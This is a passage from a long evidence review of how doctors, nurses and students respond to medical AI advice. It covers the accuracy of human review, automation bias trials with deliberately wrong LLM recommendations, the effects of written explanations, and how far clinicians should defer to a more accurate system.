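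The doctor also doesn't have to review everything. The earlier calibrated model got 10 of 100 answers wrong, and 8 of those were among the 20 it marked as doubtful. Reviewing all 100 answers would lower accuracy from 90% to 85%. If she reviewed only the 20 doubtful ones, she would correct 3.2 errors and overturn 1.2 right answers on average, raising accuracy to 92%. Much of the disagreement about human review could therefore depend on whether models can identify their own doubtful answers, which many still do badly.

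Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer corrects 4 errors for every 9 she introduces. She would still benefit patients overall if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than 2.25 times as harmful as the ones she introduced. That could be true if she reliably catches fatal drug doses and her own errors mostly involve minor choices, but that would need evidence.

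### What happens when doctors use a better model

The trial that did most to start this debate is now mainly of historical interest. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written patient cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their next steps.

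The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, though with so few cases the true difference could be from 2 to 30 points.

The trial tested access to GPT-4, so it does not show that the physicians saw excellent advice and ignored it. A physician who asked one narrow question may never have received the advice GPT-4 would have given on the whole case. Many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced chatbot before, according to the editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). The scoring may also have suited a model that readily writes out complete lists of evidence for and against, since a doctor with ten minutes per case might leave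 out a point she had considered.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is what one would expect if people can't reliably tell when the AI is wrong. Hardly any of the experiments involved language models like today's.

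That meta-analysis compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, people with AI still did better than people alone. So the results are no reason for a hospital to take AI away from its doctors, and they support letting the AI decide alone only if someone has shown that it is better on that hospital's patients.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Emanuel and his co-authors also cite, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone or the better of the two. That is a weaker result than theirs. If a doctor's review of the AI's advice doesn't change accuracy, it wastes the doctor's time but does no harm, and a hospital might keep it for other reasons. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and where they think physicians and AI work best together.

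Wachter, a physician who criticized Emanuel and Baker-Butler's article, accepted that AI often does better than doctors when it starts from a tidy set of facts, but doubted that it could extract those facts from a patient. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes their reply, which cites one of their strongest pieces of evidence, a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI interviewed each patient by text and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient with access to that recommendation. Experts rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' final ones.

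Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the study was limited to simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, at a virtual urgent care clinic, and that the experts knew which recommendations were the AI's. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. It therefore outperformed physicians only on the cases where it made a recommendation, which supports handing over selected cases but not all of them. Busy physicians also may not have read the recommendations available to them.

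### Doctors who discount the AI

To show that doctors ignore good advice, researchers need to know that the doctors saw it and how much it changed their judgments. Küper and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists and found that they relied little on advice from an AI. This conflicts with the view that experts accept whatever a machine tells them, but low reliance is a mistake only where the advice is better than the doctor's own judgment.

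*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' judgments with those they should have reached by combining their own reading with the AI's prediction. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. AI predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

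A radiologist who distrusts an AI may simply doubt its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, addressed this by giving physicians the same information attributed to two different sources. They recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, and showed each six vignettes of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, the ordinary urine test, and for the others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records.

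Huang and colleagues told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it is positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. Even so, physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI than when it came from a dipstick. About a third of the physicians ignored the AI altogether.

With this accuracy, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are infected. 40 infected and 20 uninfected patients will test positive, so a positive result raises the chance of infection from 50% to 67%. The other 10 infected and 30 uninfected patients will test negative, so a negative result lowers the chance to 25%. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to positive AI results but too little to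 negative ones. This underreliance led them to prescribe antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The physicians made a different mistake when they saw both the AI result and the dipstick result. Huang and colleagues had told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so a positive dipstick added nothing to a positive AI result. In the example, the chance of infection should have stayed at 67%, but counting the dipstick as new evidence would raise it to 80%. Physicians responded as if the two results were independent, and seeing both positive results made them more likely to prescribe. The same physicians can therefore give AI advice too little weight on its own and too much when it repeats something they already know.

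The physicians who ignored the AI resembled the others in how they practised and prescribed, though their clinics used less technology. They tended to be sceptical of the tool or to complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Some of their caution may have been reasonable. The tool drew on the patient's medical history, part of which was already in the vignette, so its result was not entirely new. Physicians may also have doubted the stated accuracy of a tool they had never used, even though Huang and colleagues asked them to assume it had clinical approval.

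The experiment is good evidence that the label "AI" can reduce trust in equally accurate information. It doesn't show how physicians would treat a chatbot, because the tool gave only a positive or negative result, with no explanation. A fluent explanation might have persuaded more of the physicians who wanted to know how the tool reached its result. The physicians were also judging invented patients, and the tool was only modestly accurate, so ignoring it made their judgments less accurate by a smaller amount than ignoring a very accurate system would have.

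### The reply from the medical profession

The American Medical Association has consistently opposed AI that works without a doctor. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies describing AI as an assistive tool, and the association insisted that physicians must oversee it. John Whyte, its chief executive, then responded to the JAMA piece in several interviews and posts.

Whyte said that some of the studies cited in the JAMA article were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report. He also cited research in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots.

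Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject that research because the participants were not ill. Each had to describe someone else's case, and a participant might turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache". The criticism is fair, but it also weakens some of their own evidence. Experts rated Google's chatbot AMIE far above physicians at taking a medical history, but actors played the patients.

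Whyte also objects that medicine is more than diagnosis and prescribing. "Zeke may be right about the tasks", he wrote of Emanuel, but medicine is "not a collection of tasks". The AMA's framework for physicians, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), likewise describes core responsibilities that stay the same as technology changes. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room.

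That question is about what patients want, while the JAMA piece is about which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes. A doctor can comfort a patient, explain the options and learn what the patient cares about without overruling an AI diagnosis that is probably better than her own. So Whyte could be right about medicine even if Emanuel is right that reviewing every diagnosis lowers accuracy. The AMA also has an interest in the answer, since it represents the doctors whose role is in question. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of doctors wanted physicians to keep the final say, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions unsupervised.

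The AMA, however, isn't telling doctors to avoid AI. In November, Whyte said physicians would have to accept using it in their practices (Southwick, 2026, *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*). The two sides differ over who should make the decision when the doctor and the AI disagree.

Ranji raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Hospitals have spent decades measuring steps in care, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and have learned that doing better on these steps doesn't always make patients healthier. Most studies that compare AI with doctors also measure such steps. In a randomised trial at primary care clinics in Kenya, an LLM improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians wrote down, but treatment failed just as often. The clinicians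 used the AI as support, so the trial didn't test AI working alone, but it suggests that a 16-point lead on a scoring sheet could mean a much smaller benefit for patients.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians who both worked on the GPT-4 trial, take a position between the AMA's and Emanuel's. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Treatment choices often have no single right answer, so the share of "right answers overturned" is harder to define for treatment than for diagnosis.

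### How far a doctor should defer

In the journal NEJM AI, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework in which how much a doctor should defer to an AI depends on their relative accuracy and on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose a doctor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90 correctly. The doctor could also have missed all 10 of the questions the AI got wrong, none of them, or about two, which is the number expected by chance.

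| Out of 100 questions | Complete overlap | Chance overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| AI wrong, doctor right | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Right if she always defers | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Right if she always knows whom to believe | 90 | 98 | 100 |

Whatever the overlap, the AI is right in 10 more of the disagreements than the doctor, because it is right in 10 more cases overall. If she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she does best by always deferring, though she would do best by never deferring if she were the more accurate of the two.

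The overlap between her errors and the AI's determines how much she could gain by choosing when to follow it. If she is wrong whenever the AI is, she can't improve on its answers. If their errors are independent, she could in principle raise accuracy from 90% to 98%. Suppose that, in 100 such cases, she keeps her own answer in 6 of the 8 disagreements where she is right and in 3 of the 18 where she is wrong. She then gets 93 right. If she keeps half of her answers in each group, she gets 85 right, fewer than the 90 she would get by always deferring to the AI.

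A doctor who examines the patient and an AI that works from the records have different information, so they should often make different mistakes. A radiologist and an AI that interpret the same image may make more of the same mistakes. By 2017, chess computers playing alone had overtaken teams of people and computers. Emanuel and his co-authors mention chess, but it is a poor guide to medicine because a chess program has the whole position, while a medical AI may have no record that a patient has stopped taking her tablets.

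To use the framework, a doctor has to know roughly how accurate she and the AI are on the kind of case she is treating. She will defer too often if she is overconfident in the AI and too rarely if she is overconfident in herself. Their relative accuracy also varies by task. An AI that beats her on rare diagnoses may do worse with atypical heart rhythms, where some recent studies still found that physicians alone did as well as AI or better.

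Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that "automation bias" is the wrong name for what trials with deliberately wrong advice show, and they criticise a trial by Qazi and colleagues on this ground. In the example, a doctor who sensibly defers every time will follow all 10 of the AI's wrong answers. A trial that tested her only on those 10 would make her look badly biased, even though always deferring gave her patients the best results she could achieve.

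As in the chest-pain story, the label would fit better if she had dismissed clear evidence against the advice. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient in either case, but the remedy differs. Teaching doctors to be more sceptical could help those who abandon their own well-founded judgment, but it would lead those who sensibly defer to a more accurate system to reject more of its right answers.

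## Do clinicians accept wrong AI advice, and does experience protect them?

A doctor who can recognise an AI's mistakes can reject them and still accept the rest of its advice. Experienced clinicians ought to be better at this, because they know more medicine and have seen more patients. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, and some experiments have compared beginners with people who have practised for years.

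### How far wrong advice lowers accuracy

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez appraises, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories, which run from normal to almost certainly cancer. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

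When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose that category about 80% of the time. On the 12 mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced radiologists 24.8% and very experienced radiologists 45.5%.

The most experienced readers did much better, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, and they may not have been any better at resisting the AI. Suppose that, on their own, the most experienced readers would have rated 75% of the mammograms correctly and the beginners 33%, and that both groups gave up 40% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. They would then have got 45% and 20% right, almost exactly the observed figures. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings to rule this out. Each group was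 also small, because the 27 participants were split into three.

Language models give reasons for their suggestions, which could make mistakes easier or harder to spot. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

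*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity, though the physicians had received no such results.

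Three doctors scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group it came from. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The group given sound advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

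These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice, or 23 points less. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

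Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares flawed advice with sound advice and can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better without AI. If these physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did them no harm overall, and the gap between the groups is the benefit of sound advice. If they would have scored 85% unaided, sound advice added nothing, and the whole gap is harm from flawed advice. The unaided physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial can't serve as the missing control group, because they were different doctors with different cases.

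In an older US study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), whose results Bihorac reports, 457 clinicians in 13 states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, both with and without AI predictions. When the predictions came from a systematically biased AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. The AI was a prediction tool, though, not a chatbot.

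Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that following wrong advice can be sensible deference. Their objection is weaker in the myasthenia case, because the vignette mentioned the drooping eyelids and the antibodies, and a physician had to set both aside to accept the diagnosis of ALS.

As Bihorac points out, everyone in the trial took the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. Still, the trial has often served as evidence that training doesn't work. A second trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an addition to this kind of training.

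### How often clinicians accept it

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, counted how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, which a fall in accuracy doesn't show. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and showed each person 21 short cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one.

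Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16.5%). Those rejections include 26 cases in which the participant did not answer within the 45-second limit. Excluding these cases, the rejection rate was 13.1%.

The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. About two-thirds of their decisions were correct, whereas someone who accepted all the advice would have been correct 48% of the time. But they received feedback after every case, and anyone keeping count would have known that the AI was wrong more often than not. A doctor using a real product that was wrong this often would presumably stop using it.

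Participants also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, before they had any feedback on the case. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Some may have had doubts but no better idea, and they could only accept or reject the advice. Choudhury and colleagues mention an earlier study in which intensive care clinicians often took part of an AI's treatment advice and rejected or postponed the rest.

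The gap in trust between right and wrong advice was about 0.7 points wider among participants with more than ten years of experience, and narrower on cases that participants found difficult. The wider gap is the study's main evidence that experience protects against wrong advice, but it is weak evidence because the analysis was exploratory and looked at how much participants said they trusted the advice, not whether they accepted it.

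Other figures in the paper suggest that the lower trust may not have led to better decisions. Two groups of participants worked through different sets of cases. In the first group, 13 of 34 people had more than ten years of experience, compared with 25 of 34 in the second. The first group accepted 185 of 374 wrong recommendations, and the second accepted 189 of 374. This is weak evidence, because the second group's different cases or the time limit could have hidden an advantage from experience.

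Nurses made up 87% of the sample, and they don't ordinarily make primary care diagnoses alone. Nobody verified the participants' professions, and the cases were based on a 2010 textbook. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate for doctors. Küper's dermatologists, who judged images from their own field, relied on AI much less.

### What explanations do to lay people and doctors

An experiment with several levels of expertise could show whether knowledge explains the difference between those nurses and dermatologists. The largest such experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

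The lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model also classified every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw one of three additions: a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation in words by GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images.

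The lay people got 69.7% of the photographs right without AI and 75.8% with it. All four forms raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
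| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations had the largest effect in both directions. In one wrong explanation, GPT-4V had to justify the image model's verdict that an irregular but harmless mole was a melanoma. It matched the mole's features to the textbook signs of melanoma, writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations. More often, GPT-4V applied a real criterion too loosely, to a feature that was faint or only partly there, which a lay person would find hard to dispute.

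When the model was right, lay people followed its written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was larger where dermatologists had judged the explanations to be poor. People who read a written explanation became worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy when the model was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they were more confident in their wrong answers.

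The explanations still did more good than harm overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations in words would be better than no AI when the AI was right more than about 61% of the time, and better than the AI's verdict alone when it was right more than about 58% of the time. But most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point, even though missing a melanoma is the more dangerous error because it can be fatal.

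The doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy a great deal. When it was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four forms of advice. Explanations in words helped least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for the verdict alone. That difference could be due to chance, so it would be premature to take explanations away from doctors on this evidence.

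Explanations may also have helped the doctors judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations in words and 0.08 with no AI. Doctors who are more confident when they are more accurate have a better idea of when to ask a colleague.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes expertise as a "firewall". In it, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. This account fits the results well, but the results also have a more mundane explanation.

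### Doctors with little to lose

Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. They worked from a photograph alone, with no history and no chance to examine the patient, so this figure is a poor guide to how well they treat real people. But it matters a great deal for the finding that wrong advice didn't harm them, because their accuracy had almost no room to fall. Each doctor saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong, and at the unaided rate the average doctor would have got about 0.3 of those right.

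Accuracy also can't show whether a doctor followed the advice. If she first thinks a rash is psoriasis, then switches to eczema because the AI suggests it, and the patient has Lyme disease, she scores zero both times. The AI has changed her mind and might change the treatment, but the experiment would record no effect. This couldn't happen in the lay people's task, because it had only two possible answers and every switch changed the score.

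The doctors also often passed over good advice. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. In nearly half of all cases, the AI had the correct diagnosis but the doctor didn't put it first, and in about a fifth, the doctor left it off their list of three. Some of the doctors' apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to use the AI's suggestions, which would have led to far more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

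The medical students did the same task as the doctors, so they are the better comparison. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, though the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 13 points. Participants with more knowledge of skin disease were also less likely to be deferential.

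That definition can't separate people who follow the AI from people who don't know the answer. A doctor who never looked at the AI's suggestions and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing every case the AI got wrong, and Xu and colleagues would then class her as deferential. Students know less, so more of them would be classed as deferential even if they ignored the AI as often as doctors did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse unaided, at least among the doctors. The finding is more convincing among lay people, because someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both misleading photographs wrong only about 9% of the time. Deferential lay people scored 65.8% unaided, and the others scored 72.5%.

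Xu and colleagues found that students relied on the AI more than doctors did, whether its advice was right or wrong. This supports the idea that expertise reduces deference, but it doesn't show that doctors are immune to bad advice.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half gave their own answer first, and the other half saw the AI's from the start. Everyone answered each case twice so that both groups would put in similar effort. Those who started with the AI's suggestion gave their second answer with it hidden.

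For both lay people and doctors, final accuracy was about the same whether they answered first or saw the AI's advice first. The share of people who were deferential was higher when the AI came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points but could have been due to chance. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for explanations in words, the form of advice they had seemed to resist most when they answered first. Xu told Columbia DBMI that physicians deferred particularly strongly when explanations came first.

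The 19-point increase amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 doctors were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each. The measure also doesn't separate doctors who deferred to the AI from those who didn't know the answer. The increase is consistent with Marcoccia and colleagues' finding that people abandon their own answers when the AI's answer is already on the screen, and it is a reason to run a larger trial with doctors.

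### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

Doctors often take advice from colleagues, and some of it is wrong. If they follow wrong advice from colleagues as readily as wrong advice from AI, the problem is how people use advice in general, and a warning about AI would address only part of it.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label.

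The radiologists' suspicion of AI therefore doesn't seem to have helped them much. Choudhury and colleagues, describing the same experiment, note that many radiologists and many of the less expert physicians repeatedly followed incorrect advice. As with the nurses, people who had a low opinion of the advice didn't reliably reject it.

Doctors may no longer have a low opinion of AI advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a randomised study that compared how senior internal medicine doctors on a teaching faculty responded to consultation advice, depending on whether they thought AI or a human specialist had written it. They rated the AI advice as highly as the specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates.

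This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that Danish doctors gave an AI result 41% less weight than an equally accurate dipstick. But the Danish doctors were comparing a new tool with a familiar test, while the faculty doctors were comparing two pieces of written advice. Doctors can judge written advice partly by its content, so its source may matter less when the content is the same. Attitudes could also have changed as AI tools became ordinary, although the two studies are too close in time and too different in design to show a trend.

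A doctor who adopts an AI's sound recommendations as readily as a specialist's is doing what Emanuel and his co-authors complain that doctors fail to do. But a doctor who treats the two sources equally would also accept an AI's mistakes as readily as a colleague's. This equal treatment also suggests that clinicians' general scepticism about machines, which might once have made them more cautious, can't be relied on to protect patients.

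### Learning from patients' results

Experience with a particular tool might protect clinicians even where medical knowledge doesn't. A doctor who has used an AI for months has seen what happened to the patients, so she ought to notice any systematic errors in its advice.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising doctors recruited online. The first had 105 participants after exclusions, with an average of 13 years in practice. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had classed 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

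The AI's classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between 70% and 20%.

The doctors generally trusted the classification and failed to correct it, although what they saw gave them all the information they needed. Their own decisions could make the AI look right. Suppose a doctor believes the labels at first and gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and 12 of the 30 others. The expected results are as follows.

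| AI's label | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 16.8 of 24 | 1.2 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| Barely sensitive | 8.4 of 12 | 3.6 of 18 | 12 of 30 |

The "sensitive" patients recovered more often because she treated them more often. But she sees 50% more recoveries among them, so the label seems to have predicted recovery. To discover the real cause, she would have to compare "sensitive" patients with the others separately among the treated and the untreated, where the recovery rates are the same, and few people keep such a tally in their heads.

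Vinas and colleagues report that the drug in the second experiment had no effect, and the doctors didn't notice that either. If patients often recover without treatment, someone who gives most of them a useless drug will see many recoveries after treatment and have few untreated patients for comparison.

Part of the failure may be reasonable, because no single doctor could be sure that the labels were wrong. Among 24 treated patients with one label and 12 with the other, recovery rates will often differ by about 15 points through luck alone. A doctor who started with some faith in the AI would be right to keep a little of it. But luck should cancel out over a hundred doctors, since it would favour the "sensitive" group for some and the other group for others, so it probably doesn't explain why the doctors as a group leaned towards the AI.

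Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users, in a task that didn't mention AI. They didn't test doctors and lay people side by side, so they could have missed a small advantage for doctors. Medical knowledge also couldn't help with the task, because the disease was fictitious and the doctors knew nothing about a patient except the label. In practice a doctor might notice that the "sensitive" patients were younger. But she would also wait weeks for each result and see these patients mixed in with hundreds of others.

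Clinicians may not notice an AI's systematic errors, even after using it for a long time. To find out whether its AI classifies patients well, a hospital would need a statistician to compare the records of treated and untreated patients across many doctors.

### Where experience helps

Experience seems to help most when clinicians know the task well and can see evidence that doesn't come from the AI. The very experienced radiologists had both advantages, and when the AI's advice was misleading, they read more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the beginners did. When Vinas and colleagues showed participants only the AI's label and the patients' results, 13 years of practice gave no obvious protection. The primary care doctors fell between these cases because they could see the skin but seldom recognised the disease.

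The kind of case matters too. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. An experienced doctor's disagreement with the AI may therefore deserve more weight when the patient's case is unusual, and less when the AI reports a faint sign that she can't see. The researchers based this pattern on examples, so it is a starting point rather than a rule for the clinic.

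None of these experiments shows whether experts resist wrong advice better or just know more answers. Testing this would require comparing the relative self-reliance (RSR) of beginners and experts on a task that both often get right unaided. Xu and colleagues' melanoma task would have been suitable, since even lay people got 70% of it right, but the doctors and students didn't do it. The distinction may not matter much for the patient, but it matters for training. If experts only know more, teaching students dermatology will protect them from a dermatology AI's mistakes. If experts have also learned when to keep their own answer, students might be able to learn that separately.

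All of the evidence comes from written cases, images or invented patients, and nearly all of it concerns diagnosis or classification. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The trials provide even less evidence about treatment, which is what doctors most often ask chatbots about.

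Years in practice are a poor measure of how safely a clinician uses AI, because many of the questions clinicians ask fall outside their own field. A doctor with 30 years of experience in one specialty who asks about another because she doesn't know the answer may be no better at rejecting a wrong one than the inexperienced radiologists were.

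## Do students mistake AI help for their own understanding?

A student who learns from a chatbot may trust a wrong answer, or she may follow a right one and overestimate what she could do without help. Better models should make the first error rarer because they give fewer wrong answers. They won't prevent the second, and they could make it more common, because a student who gets everything right with a chatbot's help makes no mistakes that would show her what she can't do alone.

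To find out whether students overrate their own ability, researchers have to ask them how well they would do without the AI, then test them without it. Many experiments ask only how well people think they did with the AI. People who overestimate that score may be overrating the AI rather than themselves.

### Judging the answer on the screen

In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 explored six science problems with the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a precise or deliberately vague opening question. The pupils judged this suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question, and rated each of ChatGPT's responses on a three-point scale. The researchers separately classed responses as good if they gave a clear explanation that required some thought, and poor if they were vague, circular or offered only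 an isolated fact.

Pupils rated 71.4% of the poor responses as clear and useful, compared with 75.9% of the good ones. They told the two apart no better than chance.

The 71.4% figure probably overstates how gullible the pupils were. It includes the middle rating, which described a response as general or incomplete, so a pupil who noticed that an answer was vague could still count as having accepted it. The poor responses also weren't necessarily false. Many pupils didn't notice that an answer explained very little, which is closer to mistaking fluent text for understanding than to believing a falsehood.

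Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any follow-up questions, for a total of 22. They followed up less than a third of the responses they rated as unsatisfactory. They also went ahead with three-quarters of the suggested questions they had judged to be poor. Some may have wanted to move on because they had six problems to finish in an hour.

The precise suggested questions produced good responses 84.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the vague ones and 38.9% for the pupils' own questions. At the end of each problem, pupils explained the science in their own words, and the researchers judged about half of these explanations to be clear, deep and accurate. Pupils who had received more good responses gave better explanations, as did those who had followed up poor responses.

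Pupils who said they knew more about the topic beforehand were worse at telling good responses from poor ones. They rated their own knowledge, and a pupil who overrates what he knows about volcanoes may also fail to notice that an answer about them is empty. Pupils with a more favourable view of AI also did worse. These are correlations in a small group, so they can't show that either factor caused the poor judgments.

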